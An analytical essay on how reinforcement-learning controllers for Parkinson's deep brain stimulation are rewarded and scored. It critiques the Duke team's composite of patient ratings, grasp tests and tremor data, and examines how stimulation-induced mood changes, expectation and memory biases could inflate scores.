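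Averaging over sessions does not remove the mistake. Suppose policy 1 produces fast grasping with little tremor in half of its sessions and slow grasping with severe tremor in the other half. Policy 2 produces fast grasping with severe tremor in half of its sessions and slow grasping with little tremor in the other half. Under both policies, grasping is fast in half of the sessions and tremor is severe in half, so any additive score of grasp speed and tremor gives them the same average. But for the patient, policy 1 is worth 50 on average and policy 2 only 30.

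Including the patient's rating helps because the patient can consider the combination and rate policy 1's good sessions highly. This is an advantage of asking for an overall opinion instead of relying on the sensors. But the grasp term still adds points in sessions where speed is useless, and its exchange rate with the rating stays the same.

The Duke score is also restricted by being linear. Cutting tremor from 90% of the session to 80% improves the score as much as cutting it from 10% to zero, although a patient might care much more, or much less, about the second change.

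One alternative is to multiply the components, so that a very low value of one limits how much the others can contribute. This fits the shirt example better. *Add or Multiply?*, a tutorial on choosing with multiple criteria, also argues for multiplying because changing the unit of a measure then multiplies every option's score by the same amount, so the order stays the same and the designers don't need to normalise.

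For the Duke score, this would mean raising each measure to the power of its weight and multiplying the results. With tremor entered as the share of the session without it, A beats B by 3.28 to 3.18, whether the designers count grasps per second or per test. If they instead divide by the percentage of the session with tremor, which seems an equally natural choice, B wins by 2.16 to 1.89. Reducing tremor from 10% to 5% of the session halves it but raises the tremor-free share only from 90% to 95%. With multiplication, the arbitrary units no longer affect the ranking, but the designers still have to choose what counts as zero.

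### Does a rating from 1 to 10 have equal steps?

The patient's rating has no natural zero, and its steps may not be equal. A rating of 8 means the patient was more satisfied than at 7, but the step from 7 to 8 need not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5. Grasps per second do have equal steps, since going from 1 to 2 adds as much speed as going from 2 to 3. Statisticians call a scale with equal steps an interval scale, and a scale on which only the order carries information an ordinal scale.

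Averages and weighted sums are reliable only if every step on a scale represents the same change in what is being measured. Suppose a patient rates two sessions under policy X as 7 and 7, and two sessions under policy Y as 5 and 10. Y has the higher average rating, 7.5 to 7. But if this patient uses 5 to mean "I would not want to live like this" (a satisfaction of 20), 7 to mean "fine" (70) and 10 to mean "very good" (90), then average satisfaction is 70 under X and 55 under Y. Choosing the policy with the higher average rating would therefore be a mistake, even though the patient used the scale consistently and ranked every session correctly.

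The rating scale also has a ceiling, so a patient who gives the first session a 10 cannot report that the next one was better. If this happens often, the ratings will bunch near the top and the rating's effective weight will fall.

Asking patients only whether they were satisfied would be a mistake, because finer scales carry more information. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, collected 11-point answers to 1,020 questions about social attitudes from 39 people in Thailand and tried to predict how a group would answer from the responses of a few individuals. A trained model needed about 54% fewer individuals than simple averaging to do equally well with 11-point answers, but had almost no advantage with yes-or-no answers. Combining different people's opinions is a different problem from combining a rating with a tremor reading,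 but the study's way of scoring predictions is useful here. It compared the predicted and actual shares of people at or below each point on the scale, so small errors were penalized less than large ones.

The Duke team could treat ratings similarly, by reporting the share of sessions that a patient rated at least 6, at least 7, at least 8 and so on. If one policy has the higher share at every cutoff, it is better however the patient spaces the steps on the scale. If each policy has the higher share at some cutoffs, the ranking depends on the spacing, and a plain average does not show this. The team's tremor score already uses a cutoff in much the same way, so it does not assume that moderate tremor is twice as bad as mild.

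One can also use only the order of the sessions on all three components. Saltelli and colleagues describe a method, dating back to the Marquis de Condorcet, that compares options in pairs. Each measure gives its whole weight to whichever option does better on it, regardless of the margin. With this method, weights do measure importance, and units and scaling make no difference. Session A gets 50% for its higher rating, and Session B gets 25% for grasp speed and 25% for tremor, so they tie. With these weights, a session with the higher rating can never lose.

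The drawback is that the method ignores the size of the differences. A session with 5% tremor gets the same credit for beating one with 6% as for beating one with 95%, so a policy that nearly eliminated the tremor would get no more credit than one that barely reduced it.

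## Trained on brain signals, judged by the composite: results in four patients

The Duke team trained its policies using only beta power and the strength of the stimulation. It then judged them by the composite of the patient's rating, the grasp test and the watch data. The October paper gives both the training score and the composite for the same 24 policies, six per patient, so readers can check how well the training score served as a proxy for the composite.

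### The training reward

After each two-second step, the controller received one of two rewards:

beta power above the threshold: reward = −1 − c × a

beta power below the threshold: reward = −c × a

Here a is the amplitude as a fraction of the patient's continuous setting, and c is 0.3 in the February paper and 0.2 in the October paper. No step earns points, so the best policy is the one that loses the fewest. Gao and colleagues set a strict threshold for each patient, with only the lowest fifth of the beta readings from early testing falling below it.

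The c term is meant to save battery power, and its size sets how much that saving counts against high beta power. For the three patients whose amplitude could not go below 60%, the most a policy could save in one step with c at 0.2 was 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 points. One step of high beta power subtracts 1 point, which takes 12.5 steps (25 seconds) at the lowest amplitude to offset. With c at 0.3, it takes about 17 seconds. The team gives no reason for either value or for the change.

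The threshold also makes the reward all-or-nothing. Beta power slightly above it is penalized as much as beta power far above it, so a policy gains nothing by bringing a very high reading halfway down. If no permitted amplitude gets the reading under the threshold, stimulation only lowers the reward, and the policy with the highest return stays at the minimum amplitude. That would be a bad response to a patient whose symptoms are breaking through, though the clinicians' lower limit prevents the policy from reducing stimulation even further.

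*Neuromorphic Energy-Aware Learning for Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* (2026) proposes a reward that avoids this. When beta power is above the threshold, the penalty grows with the excess and energy use doesn't count. Below the threshold, the reward is positive and rises as the controller uses less energy. Cutting stimulation while beta power is high therefore doesn't increase the reward for that step. The policy can still trade beta control for energy savings, because the rewards add up across steps and saving energy in many steps below the threshold can offset the penalties from a few above it.

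### How the composite came back in

Gao and colleagues left the patient-side measures out of training because each is taken only once per session. If a patient gives a ten-minute session a rating of 4, the rating does not show which of the 300 amplitudes was wrong.

These measures could still influence which policies patients received, because they were part of the return that the team used to rank candidates between visits. After each visit, the team either fine-tuned that day's top performers or trained new policies from scratch. The measures could also affect the training data, because the team considered adding recordings from learned policies only once those policies did significantly better than the random controller on beta power and the three patient-side measures.

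Choosing among finished policies optimizes for a score less strongly than training does. The team picked from a short list, whereas training repeatedly adjusts a network's roughly 120,000 connections to raise the reward. But both favour whatever scores well, so a policy that does well because of a quirk in the composite is as likely to be chosen as one that does equally well because it helps the patient.

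Choosing the policy with the highest score also favours policies that scored well by chance. If six policies are equally good and their scores differ only through noise, the top score will on average be about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, and that lead will disappear on a retest.

Choosing among already trained policies can make a large difference. *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which shares authors with the October paper, took a fixed set of policies and estimated which would earn the highest return for each type of participant. In a university probability course, this method improved learning outcomes by 208% compared with selection rules written by the instructors, with no further training of the policies. Selection would presumably follow the return just as closely if the return measured the wrong thing.

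### Less stimulation, and no clear loss

In the clinic, the learned policies used 20% to 55% less stimulation energy than continuous stimulation, a statistically significant difference in all four patients. Some saving was almost guaranteed, since the policies could only choose amplitudes at or below the continuous setting. A controller that picked at random between 60% and 100% of that setting would average 80%. Saving energy without making the patients worse was harder.

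Gao and colleagues used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test to compare the controllers on mean beta power, grasp speed, rating and tremor. The test ranks the sessions from both controllers together and checks whether one controller's sessions rank higher than chance would explain. Four measures, four patients and two versions of the learned policy (full-sized and compressed) gave 32 comparisons with continuous stimulation, and the great majority showed no significant difference. They conclude that the policies achieved "non-inferior control efficacy".

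This conclusion is too strong, because a non-significant result can mean either that two treatments are equally good or that the study was too small to detect a difference. Participant 2 spent 80 minutes on the full-sized learned policies in sessions of 5 to 20 minutes, or between 4 and 16 sessions.

Suppose a patient tries each controller in eight sessions, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the learned policy is really one point worse, a standard test will miss the difference about three times in four.

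To show non-inferiority, researchers normally set in advance the largest loss they would accept (the margin), say one rating point, then check whether the data rule out anything worse. If the learned policy's average rating in this invented trial were 0.3 points lower, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.9 points worse to 1.3 points better. The difference would not be significant, but a loss of more than one point would remain quite possible. The Duke team does not report such a margin.

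Each patient spent only 36 to 52 minutes with stimulation off, yet most of the measures differed significantly from continuous stimulation. The tests could therefore detect a large loss of benefit, and the learned policies were probably much better than no treatment. But the tests could easily have missed a moderate loss, and four patients are too few to show how often the approach would fail in other people.

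The energy saving also needs careful interpretation, because both the pulses and the electronics use power. In the team's test, the whole system ran for 227 minutes with the full-sized policies and 247 minutes with the random controller before either the tablet or the implant fell to 10% charge. The team gives no figure for continuous stimulation, so the test does not show how much battery life a patient would gain.

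It is also unclear how much of the saving came from learning. According to the *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, a group led by Dennis Turner, a neurosurgeon on the Duke team, recruited six patients and used a proportional-integral controller, a standard engineering rule that adjusts stimulation according to how far beta power is from its target and how much error has built up over time. The group reports similar clinical results and lower power use. The February paper did not include this controller in its clinical comparison.

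### Two scores for the same policies

The October tables list the training return and the human return of every policy. They show that the training reward is not a reliable guide to the patient's side. The policy with the highest training return also has a high human return, but the policy with the second-highest training return has the lowest human return of all six in every patient.

| Patient | Best human return | Human return of the policy ranked 1st by training return | Human return of the policy ranked 2nd |
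|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 187.36 | 182.12 (2.8% below the best) | 104.80 (44.1% below) |
| 1 | 240.47 | 229.38 (4.6% below) | 186.45 (22.5% below) |
| 2 | 165.62 | 163.55 (1.2% below) | 69.42 (58.1% below) |
| 3 | 154.89 | 154.89 (the best) | 66.20 (57.3% below) |

The mismatch between training return and the composite is most striking in Patient 2. The two policies with the best training returns have scores of −79.18 and −80.63, a gap of 1.45 points, or about one and a half steps of high beta power, but their human returns are 163.55 and 69.42. The other four policies have much worse training returns, from −142 to −155, yet their human returns are between 158 and 166, similar to the top policy's.

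The percentages depend on the scale of the human return, which is unclear. If the team added a constant to keep the scores positive, the real shortfalls are larger than those in the table, but the order of the policies would not change. All of this assumes that tremor lowers the human return, as the team surely intended.

One of the six policies for each patient involved no learning and held the amplitude at the permitted minimum throughout. Gao and colleagues included it as a worst-case benchmark. The tables don't label it, but it seems likely to be the one with the lowest human return. If it is, a controller that ignores the brain signal beat four of the five learned policies on the reward they were trained to maximise. If it isn't, training produced a policy in each of the four patients that did well on the training reward and badly on the composite, even though clinicians had screened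 the candidates for at least moderate effectiveness.

Low energy use cannot fully explain this policy's high rank. For patient 2, its training return is about 62 points higher than the third-ranked policy's. With c at 0.2, staying at the minimum instead of full amplitude raises the return by at most 24 points over ten minutes and 48 over twenty. Either beta power was also below the threshold more often, or the sessions were shorter.

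Every step subtracts points, so a longer session has a lower total return unless later steps are heavily discounted. The discounting here was light, and the team may not have discounted these totals at all. A step can subtract at most 1.2 points, so with γ at 0.99 even an endless session could not total less than −120, yet 16 of the 24 training returns are below that. The team does not report the session lengths for each policy, so some of the differences in training return may reflect how long the sessions lasted.

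### Why the correlations are negative

Gao and colleagues correlate the two scores using Pearson's coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. For the four patients it is −0.396, −0.477, −0.599 and −0.275. Taken at face value, these correlations mean that policies with better training returns tended to be worse for patients.

The coefficient depends on how far each value lies from its own average:

r = sum of (training deviation × human deviation) ÷ √(sum of squared training deviations × sum of squared human deviations)

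For patient 0, the average training return is −111.64 and the average human return is 164.89.

| Policy | Training return | Human return | Training deviation | Human deviation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −64.18 | 182.12 | 47.46 | 17.23 | 818 |
| 1 | −128.96 | 187.36 | −17.32 | 22.47 | −389 |
| 2 | −131.37 | 174.78 | −19.73 | 9.89 | −195 |
| 3 | −134.84 | 182.23 | −23.20 | 17.34 | −402 |
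| 4 | −129.82 | 158.04 | −18.18 | −6.85 | 124 |
| 5 | −80.69 | 104.80 | 30.95 | −60.09 | −1,860 |

The products sum to −1,904. The squared deviations sum to 4,768 for the training return and 4,858 for the human return, and the square root of the product of these two sums is about 4,813. Dividing −1,904 by 4,813 gives −0.396, which matches the published figure.

The team's explanation for the negative correlations, that the training reward "only issues penalties" while the human returns are all positive, cannot be right. Adding 1,000 to every training return would make them all positive, but the average would also rise by 1,000, so the deviations and the correlation would stay the same. The paper's experiment with simulated dialogues is a counterexample. All eight policies there have negative training returns, and six of them have positive scores on the second measure. Across those six, the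 correlation is about 0.43.

Policy 5 causes the negative correlation for patient 0. It has a good training return but a very low human return, and its product of −1,860 accounts for nearly the whole sum. Without each patient's policy with the lowest human return, the correlation becomes 0.24 for patient 0, 0.34 for patient 2 and 0.77 for patient 3, but stays negative for patient 1, at −0.52.

None of these numbers is very reliable with five or six policies per patient. But if the outlier is the fixed-minimum benchmark, then for three patients the two scores agreed at least loosely among the policies the team had trained, and the negative correlations mostly show that the training reward rates weak stimulation too highly.

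The individual measures also seem only loosely related to beta power. Across all the clinical sessions, the team found low correlations between beta power and grasp speed in either hand. For tremor and the patient's rating, the correlations were low to moderate in three patients and strong in one. The team's practical conclusion that a policy's human return has to be estimated separately therefore holds up, even though its explanation of the signs does not.

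### Estimating the human return from old sessions

The October method is meant for a policy that no patient has tried. It starts with the assumption that the human return is a discounted sum of small rewards, one for each step:

human return = h₀ + γh₁ + γ²h₂ + …

Nobody observes the h's, and it is doubtful that a patient's rating works like this. The assumption is attractive because standard off-policy evaluation methods work much better with a reward at every step.

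The simplest way to supply these rewards, which Gao and colleagues call rescaling, is to assign the whole return to the last step and zero to every other step. This works badly with importance sampling, because the weight on a reward at the last step depends on how well all 300 actions match the new policy, while the weight at step 10 depends only on the first ten. Gao and colleagues prove that spreading the return across the steps makes the estimate vary less if the human rewards are not negative on average and certain quantities involving the weights are positively correlated.

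To spread the return over a session's steps, the team trains a neural network that reads the session both forwards and backwards and produces one reward for each step. The discounted rewards should add up to the recorded human return, but many different sets of rewards meet this condition. With three steps, a γ of 0.9 and a return of 8.13, the rewards could be 3, 3 and 3, or 8.13, 0 and 0, or 0, 0 and about 10.04.

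The method narrows the choice by treating similar steps alike. A second network compresses each step, with its brain readings and amplitude, into a short list of numbers, or a point in a latent space. The team trains this network to reproduce the brain readings, the training rewards and the human return from those numbers, so steps that lead to similar results tend to lie close together.

For each step, the method then finds the nearest points from the recorded sessions and pulls the step's reward towards (1 − γ) times the human returns of the sessions they came from. It uses this factor because a constant reward of (1 − γ)h, continued forever, has a discounted total of h. With γ at 0.99, a neighbour from a session with a return of 8 pulls the reward towards 0.08, and one from a session with a return of 5 pulls it towards 0.05. This pull is the regulariser, a term that steers the network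 towards one kind of solution when many fit the data. The team chose a constant that sets the regulariser's strength relative to matching the total.

The reconstructed rewards are informed guesses that nobody can check directly, because no patient ever rated a two-second step. In the last stage, the team runs a standard estimator with these rewards in place of the training rewards. It tried four estimators, including importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation. Fitted Q-evaluation learns to use the current brain readings and amplitude to predict the total future reward, assuming that the new policy takes over from there.

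The team then compared the estimates with the human returns measured in the clinic. The error is the average gap between the two. The rank correlation is 1 if the method puts the policies in the right order and around 0 if the order is no better than chance. Regret is the fraction of the best policy's return that a clinic would lose by choosing the policy with the highest estimate. In the table, the first number in each cell is for rescaling and the second is for the reconstructed rewards.

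| Patient and estimator | Error | Rank correlation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 0, importance sampling | 0.74, 0.17 | 0.65, 0.74 | 0.05, 0.04 |
| Patient 0, fitted Q-evaluation | 0.63, 0.27 | 0.49, 0.58 | 0.05, 0.03 |
| Patient 2, importance sampling | 0.70, 0.33 | 0.71, 0.90 | 0.08, 0.08 |
| Patient 2, fitted Q-evaluation | 0.81, 0.38 | 0.67, 0.93 | 0.08, 0.08 |

Reconstruction cuts the error by more than half in all four rows and improves the ranking. It helps much less with choosing the best policy, which is the decision a clinic cares about most. The team attributes the similar regrets to the initial screening, which left several policies with human returns close to one another.

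For patient 2, the regrets don't match the reported returns. Five of this patient's six policies have human returns within 4.3% of the best, so choosing among them could not produce a regret of 0.08. The sixth policy's return is 58% below the best, so choosing it in even one of the three averaged runs would give a regret of at least 0.19. The team may have calculated regret on a different scale from the returns it reported.

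The high rank correlations for patient 2 should also be treated with caution. The five good policies have human returns between 158.53 and 165.62, and the paper gives no margins of error for them. Each figure comes from only about ten sessions, so the true order could well be different. Even a perfect estimate would predict only the composite, including any double counting or odd weighting of its parts.

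### Rewards built only from device signals

Two later controllers, tested only on simulated brains, use no patient-side measures in training or evaluation. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Controller for Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, Ravivarapu, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) use a reward that depends only on beta power. Its size is proportional to the square of beta power's distance from a threshold, and it is positive below the threshold and negative above it. They also intend the reward to discourage unnecessary stimulation, but the formula has no term for stimulation.

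Gupta, Carter and colleagues (2026), in *Bandit Algorithms for Deep Brain Stimulation*, add up three device signals. Their controller is a multi-armed bandit, a simple kind of learning software that repeatedly chooses from a fixed list of options and keeps track of which pays best. The list has 31 combinations of pulse frequency and amplitude. The software tries each for one second, discards the worst, and gradually settles on a favourite, usually in less than two minutes. The reward is:

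reward = −0.7 × beta power + 0.1 × time without current − 0.2 × strength of current

The team scales all three signals to run from 0 to 1, so their weights can be compared directly. Under these weights, raising the current from the bottom of its range to the top is worthwhile only if it lowers beta power by at least two sevenths (about 29%) of beta power's range. The team doesn't explain in the paper why it chose these weights.

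The middle term probably has almost no effect on the score. Each pulse lasts 300 millionths of a second, so the current is off for about 98.4% of the time at the lowest frequency, 55 pulses per second, and 94.6% at the highest, 180 pulses per second. If the software averages this over a one-second trial, moving between those two frequencies changes the score by less than 0.004 points. The term also overlaps with the one for current, since both favour less stimulation.

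In the simulation, the controller reached lower beta power than either continuous stimulation or a deep-learning controller, and it used less power than both. But beta power ended up about 45% below that of the simulated healthy brain. Gupta and colleagues take low beta power as a sign that symptoms are under control. The reward keeps rising as beta power falls, even below the healthy level, and the formula includes no measure of whether the patient feels better or worse.

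The patient has a role in this design outside the sum: they can reject a setting that causes discomfort, and the software removes it from the list. In one simulated example, the user rejected the top-ranked setting after 75 rounds, and by round 111 the software had settled on the second-ranked one. With this veto, the design doesn't need to weigh discomfort against beta power, and no amount of energy saving can bring back a setting the patient has refused. The drawback is that the veto treats mild and severe discomfort the same, and gives the software no information about which of the remaining settings the patient would prefer.

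## How each component could rise without the patient being better off

A policy can raise the Duke score by treating the patient better, or by improving one of the three measurements without helping the patient. Clinicians have already seen some examples of the second kind when adjusting implants by hand, and the rest are only plausible. The Duke policies had little opportunity to find any of them, because they could change only the amplitude, within limits set by clinicians, and the team did not train them on the score. A controller trained directly on the score that could change more settings would have much more opportunity.

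### Stimulation can change the mood of the person giving the rating

The patient's rating is the component most likely to rise without the patient being better off, because the treatment acts on the brain of the person giving the rating. Gao and colleagues report that the Duke patients had electrodes in both the subthalamic nucleus and the globus pallidus. An electrode passes through only about 5 millimetres of the subthalamic nucleus, which has areas for movement, thinking and emotion. Current meant for the movement area can spread to the other two.

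*Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes a 73-year-old man whose hand tremor had got worse. His clinicians raised the voltage on one side of the brain and switched on an additional, lower contact on the other. Fifteen minutes later he was talkative and agitated, and could not stop laughing. After he went home, he grabbed a waitress in a restaurant. He later described himself as "doing things he wanted to do but also did not want to do".

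The clinicians then repeated the change while filming him, and measured his mood with a questionnaire on which lower scores mean a better mood. He scored 51 at his usual settings and 43 after they raised the voltage on the right side. When they added the lower contact on the left, his score fell to −4, and he paced the room and grabbed an examiner's leg. He scored 46 after they returned him to his usual settings.

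A composite like Duke's might have favoured this setting. The clinicians had first tried it to treat tremor, and the man's report of his mood improved by nearly 50 points. He might still have rated the session poorly, since Coutinho and colleagues say he was in significant distress. But *Hypomania as an adverse effect of subthalamic nucleus stimulation* (2006) describes two patients who reported no side effects, while their families reported harmful behaviour. Hypomania is a milder form of mania, with high spirits, restlessness and poor judgment. Both patients moved much better after surgery and would presumably have rated their treatment highly.

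Coutinho and colleagues estimate that about 4% to 15% of patients with subthalamic stimulation have elevated mood. *Elevated Mood States in Patients With Parkinson's Disease* reviewed the charts of 82 patients and found it in nine. It can be more common when clinicians look for it. *Theta Oscillations at Subthalamic Region Predicts Hypomania State After Deep Brain Stimulation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used records of the first programming visit, when doctors tested every contact in turn at up to 3.5 volts. Of the 106 electrodes analyzed, 24 had a contact that set off hypomania within a minute. One patient invited the doctors to a meal and showed them his ancient coins, and another rushed off to walk. Only three of the 22 affected patients said they felt an urge to act this way, while doctors and caregivers noticed the behavior in the rest.

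The contact that lifts mood is often also the best one for movement. In 13 of the 24 cases reported by Chen and colleagues, doctors chose this contact for long-term treatment. Their table of patients shows that in all 13 cases, the voltage that first set off hypomania was lower than the voltage the patient later used every day. In eight of them, it was between 60% and 100% of the daily voltage, which is the amplitude range the policies could use for three of the four Duke patients.

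Those eight patients were probably not hypomanic all day, or their doctors would have changed the settings. The first tests took place a month after surgery and without medication, and the mood effect may have worn off later. But a policy that keeps raising and lowering the amplitude differs from steady stimulation, so a clinic would have to check whether the effect comes back.

Stimulation can also shift a patient's judgments without causing obvious hypomania. *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* summarises experiments from Valerie Voon's laboratory in which subthalamic stimulation made Parkinson's patients' emotional responses more positive. The experiments used 10 pulses per second, whereas treatment usually uses around 130, so the effect in ordinary treatment may be different. Such a shift would be hard to detect from ratings, since a patient could say 8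 instead of 7 either because everything seems slightly nicer or because their hand is steadier.

Mood does not always improve. *The Quantitative Measurement of Reversible Acute Depression after Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* cites an analysis of 18 studies that used a Parkinson's scale covering mood, behaviour and thinking. Scores improved in ten studies, worsened in six and stayed the same in two. So for some patients, low mood could lower the rating of a policy that controls movement well. That may be right, since low mood matters to the patient, but the rating is a poor measure of motor benefit whether mood raises or lowers it.

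### Patients who asked for more

Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes a 33-year-old German man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety who had electrodes stimulating his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. After a battery replacement, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety at each setting from 1 to 10.

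At 1 volt the patient rated his happiness at about 2 and his anxiety at 8. At 2 volts the ratings were 3 and 6. At 4 volts his happiness reached 10 and his anxiety disappeared. At 5 volts he called the feeling "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7. The two men settled on 3 volts, where both ratings were close to normal.

A policy optimised for his happiness rating would have gone past 3 volts to at least 4. Adding the anxiety rating would not have kept it at 3, because anxiety was lowest at 4 volts. The anxiety rating would have counted only against the step from 4 to 5.

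The next day the man asked Synofzik to turn the voltage up before he went home, because he wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused. After a while the man stopped coming to his check-ups.

The patient made his request at the moderate setting, a day after the test, so it's hard to dismiss his view of what was good for him as a product of euphoria. Synofzik and his co-authors did not think that raising someone's happiness this way was necessarily unethical, but they objected that nobody had shown it to benefit the person and that the treatment is expensive. The problem for a treatment score is that his rating reflected how he felt for a few minutes, while the clinicians wanted to know which setting would let him live well for months.

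Nautilus also retells a more extreme case, reported in 1986. A woman with chronic pain had an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and a control that let her adjust the current herself. She found the stimulation erotic at nearly full power and spent whole days using it. She neglected her family and her hygiene, repeatedly developed an irregular heartbeat, and had an open sore on the finger she used to turn the control. A treatment policy that learned from how often she used the control would have received a very high score. *Self-stimulatory behavior associated with deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (Morgan, 2006) raised the same concern about Parkinson's treatment.

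These are extreme cases, and most Parkinson's patients don't seem to want a button. Kubu, Vitek and colleagues found that patients' desire to control their own stimulator fell significantly during treatment, and fell more in those who came to feel more in control of their lives overall. For the Duke score, a search procedure finding a setting that produces a little euphoria is a greater risk than patients demanding it. Something similar can happen when developers train a chatbot on its users' approval, though a chatbot can affect the user's mood only through what it writes.

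### Expectation and changing standards

Patients also respond to what they believe about their treatment. Mercado, Constantoyannis and colleagues (2006), in *Expectation and the Placebo Effect in Parkinson's Disease Patients*, tested ten people with subthalamic stimulators after 12 hours without medication or stimulation. They examined each person with the stimulator on and off, both when the patient knew which it was and when the patient did not. The examiner never knew whether it was on. The table gives the average scores on a standard motor examination and on the part that covers slowness. Higher scores are worse.

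| | Whole examination: off | On | Improvement | Slowness: off | On | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient knows | 50.7 | 30.6 | 20.1 | 19.0 | 10.4 | 8.6 |
| Patient does not know | 47.6 | 34.5 | 13.1 | 17.3 | 12.4 | 4.9 |

About a third of the improvement in the informed condition (7.0 of 20.1 points) depended on the patient being informed. For slowness, the share was 43%. These figures are rough because there were only ten patients. The effect of being informed was barely statistically significant for the whole examination (p = 0.049) and fell just short for slowness (p = 0.059). Mercado and colleagues found no significant effect on tremor.

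Expectation may affect the grasp test even though a sensor does the measuring. A patient who expects a new controller to work may rate it higher and also move faster. The faster movement is a real benefit during the session, but it should not be credited to the policy, because any policy the patient believed in would have had the same effect. It may also fade once the novelty wears off.

Expectation matters most when patients can tell the learned policies from continuous stimulation. If two learned policies feel alike, expectation should add about the same to both scores. But a policy could gain an advantage if patients noticed its changes in stimulation. Mercado and colleagues mention that some patients can feel almost at once when their stimulator comes on, but typically not when it goes off. A policy that let the amplitude drift down and then raised it sharply might therefore give a patient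 repeated signs that the treatment was working and few signs that it had stopped. Nobody has reported this, but it would be easy to look for in the recordings.

The patient's standards can also change between visits, which quality-of-life researchers call response shift. Suppose a patient arrives with bad tremor and rates a fairly good session 8. After six months of better control, the patient is used to a steady hand and rates an identical session 6. Policies tested later would then look worse than equally good ones tested earlier. Conversely, as the disease progresses, the patient may come to expect less and give an 8 to a session they would once have rated 6.

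The Duke team already had a good way to correct for this, because it ran continuous stimulation between policies on testing days. Subtracting that day's rating for continuous stimulation from each policy's rating would remove most of any slow drift in standards. The description of the October score does not include this subtraction.

### How a session turns into a rating

The October method treats the end-of-session score as a discounted sum of small rewards. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, the first minute of a ten-minute session gets 27% of the total weight and the last minute gets 2%.

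Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments*, asked 154 people having a colonoscopy and 133 having kidney stones broken up to report their pain throughout the procedure and to judge the total amount afterwards. These later judgments were strongly related to the pain at its worst moment and in the last three minutes. The length of the procedure made little difference, although some colonoscopies took over an hour and others only a few minutes. This pattern is known as the peak-end rule.

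*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) then tested the rule in a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for a short extra time at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what had come before. These patients reported less pain in the final moments (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10) and rated the whole experience as less unpleasant (4.4 against 4.9). They were also somewhat more likely to return for another colonoscopy in later years, so the better memory may have done them some good. Still, the doctors improved the rating by adding discomfort, and a treatment policy could do the same.

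The table compares two ways to compute a rating for three invented ten-minute sessions. The patient's comfort is 8 in good minutes and 3 in bad ones. The discounted column uses a weighted average with γ = 0.99, and the peak-end column averages the worst minute and the last one.

| Session | Plain average | Discounted | Peak-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First minute bad | 7.5 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Last minute bad | 7.5 | 7.9 | 3.0 |
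| First five minutes bad | 5.5 | 3.9 | 5.5 |

The session with the bad last minute is the best of the three under discounting but clearly the worst under the peak-end rule. The peak-end rating is also the same whether a session starts with one bad minute or five, so a policy optimised for it would gain nothing by ending a bad spell sooner, as long as the session finished well.

The Duke method can still match any rating in its data, because it can assign very large rewards to late steps. But if it has credited the early minutes with a rating that really came from the last minute, it will overestimate a new policy that starts well and finishes badly. A rating based on the worst moment is also hard to split into separate rewards, because whether a given minute matters depends on whether another was worse.

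The simpler rescaling approach, which puts the whole return on the last step, is compatible with any way a patient might form a rating. Reconstruction still gave more accurate estimates, so treating the rating as a discounted sum may have been good enough for the policies Gao and colleagues tested. If each policy behaved much the same from start to finish, it would hardly matter which minutes the patient remembered. The assumption would matter much more for a policy trained on the reconstructed rewards.

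The end of the session probably had some effect on the ratings of Duke's patients, because they gave them after the grasp test. Someone who has just had trouble opening their hand will probably have that in mind when choosing a number, so those ten seconds affect the score twice, through the test result and through the rating. Nobody has tested whether these patients followed the peak-end rule, though, and ten minutes of brain stimulation is a much milder experience than a colonoscopy in the 1990s.

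### Ten seconds of grasping

The grasp test covers less than 2% of a ten-minute session. A policy that controlled symptoms well only around the time of the test would still get full marks on the test.

A burst of strong stimulation during the test would come too late to relieve most of a patient's slowness. Mercado and colleagues note that stimulation usually relieves tremor and stiffness in under a minute, while most of the improvement in slowness builds up over several minutes. A policy would therefore have to stimulate well for the last several minutes of a session. That is most of a ten-minute session, but in a twenty-minute session the stimulation could be poor for the first half. The Duke policies also had no clock, so they couldn't time their stimulation to a test.

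If relief from slowness takes minutes to build up, some of it probably takes minutes to fade, so a policy that stimulated too weakly could still score well on grasp speed because of the continuous stimulation before it. This could happen even if the policy had not learned to exploit the score. Mercado and colleagues guarded against this carryover by leaving the stimulator off for ten minutes after each examination and waiting 15 minutes before the next. A short session directly after continuous stimulation gives much less protection. Tremor is less affected, at least in the two Duke patients whose tremor returned within seconds.

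Grasp speed also depends on how hard the patient tries and how tired the hand is. A testing day included several sessions, each with its own grasp test, so the patient may have been more tired when the last policies were tested. Over months, practice could have the opposite effect and raise grasp speed. Nagrale, Yousefi and colleagues (2023) worked on tuning psychiatric stimulation with a reaction-time task, and they mention in *In silico development and validation of Bayesian methods* that people get slightly better at the task over the first 100 to 200 trials. There is probably less to learn in opening and closing a fist, but the direction of the bias is worrying. Gao and colleagues say that policies trained later tended to be better because the team had more data by then. If the team also tested them later, a patient who had simply got better at the test would produce the same pattern.

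Faster movement raises the grasp score, but the formula doesn't include how wide the hand opens, even though small movements are as much a part of the disease as slow ones. If the sensor counts a partly open hand as open, a patient can raise the score by making quicker, smaller movements.

Stimulation can also increase speed while reducing self-control. In *Hyperdirect projections from the supplementary motor area mediate subthalamic stimulation effects*, 19 Parkinson's patients had to respond to one signal and hold back at another. With stimulation on, they reacted faster but also responded more often when they should have held back. The size of both changes was related to how far the stimulation reached the same bundle of nerve fibres, which suggests a common cause. The grasp test doesn't require patients to hold back, so it would detect the increase in speed but not the loss of self-control.

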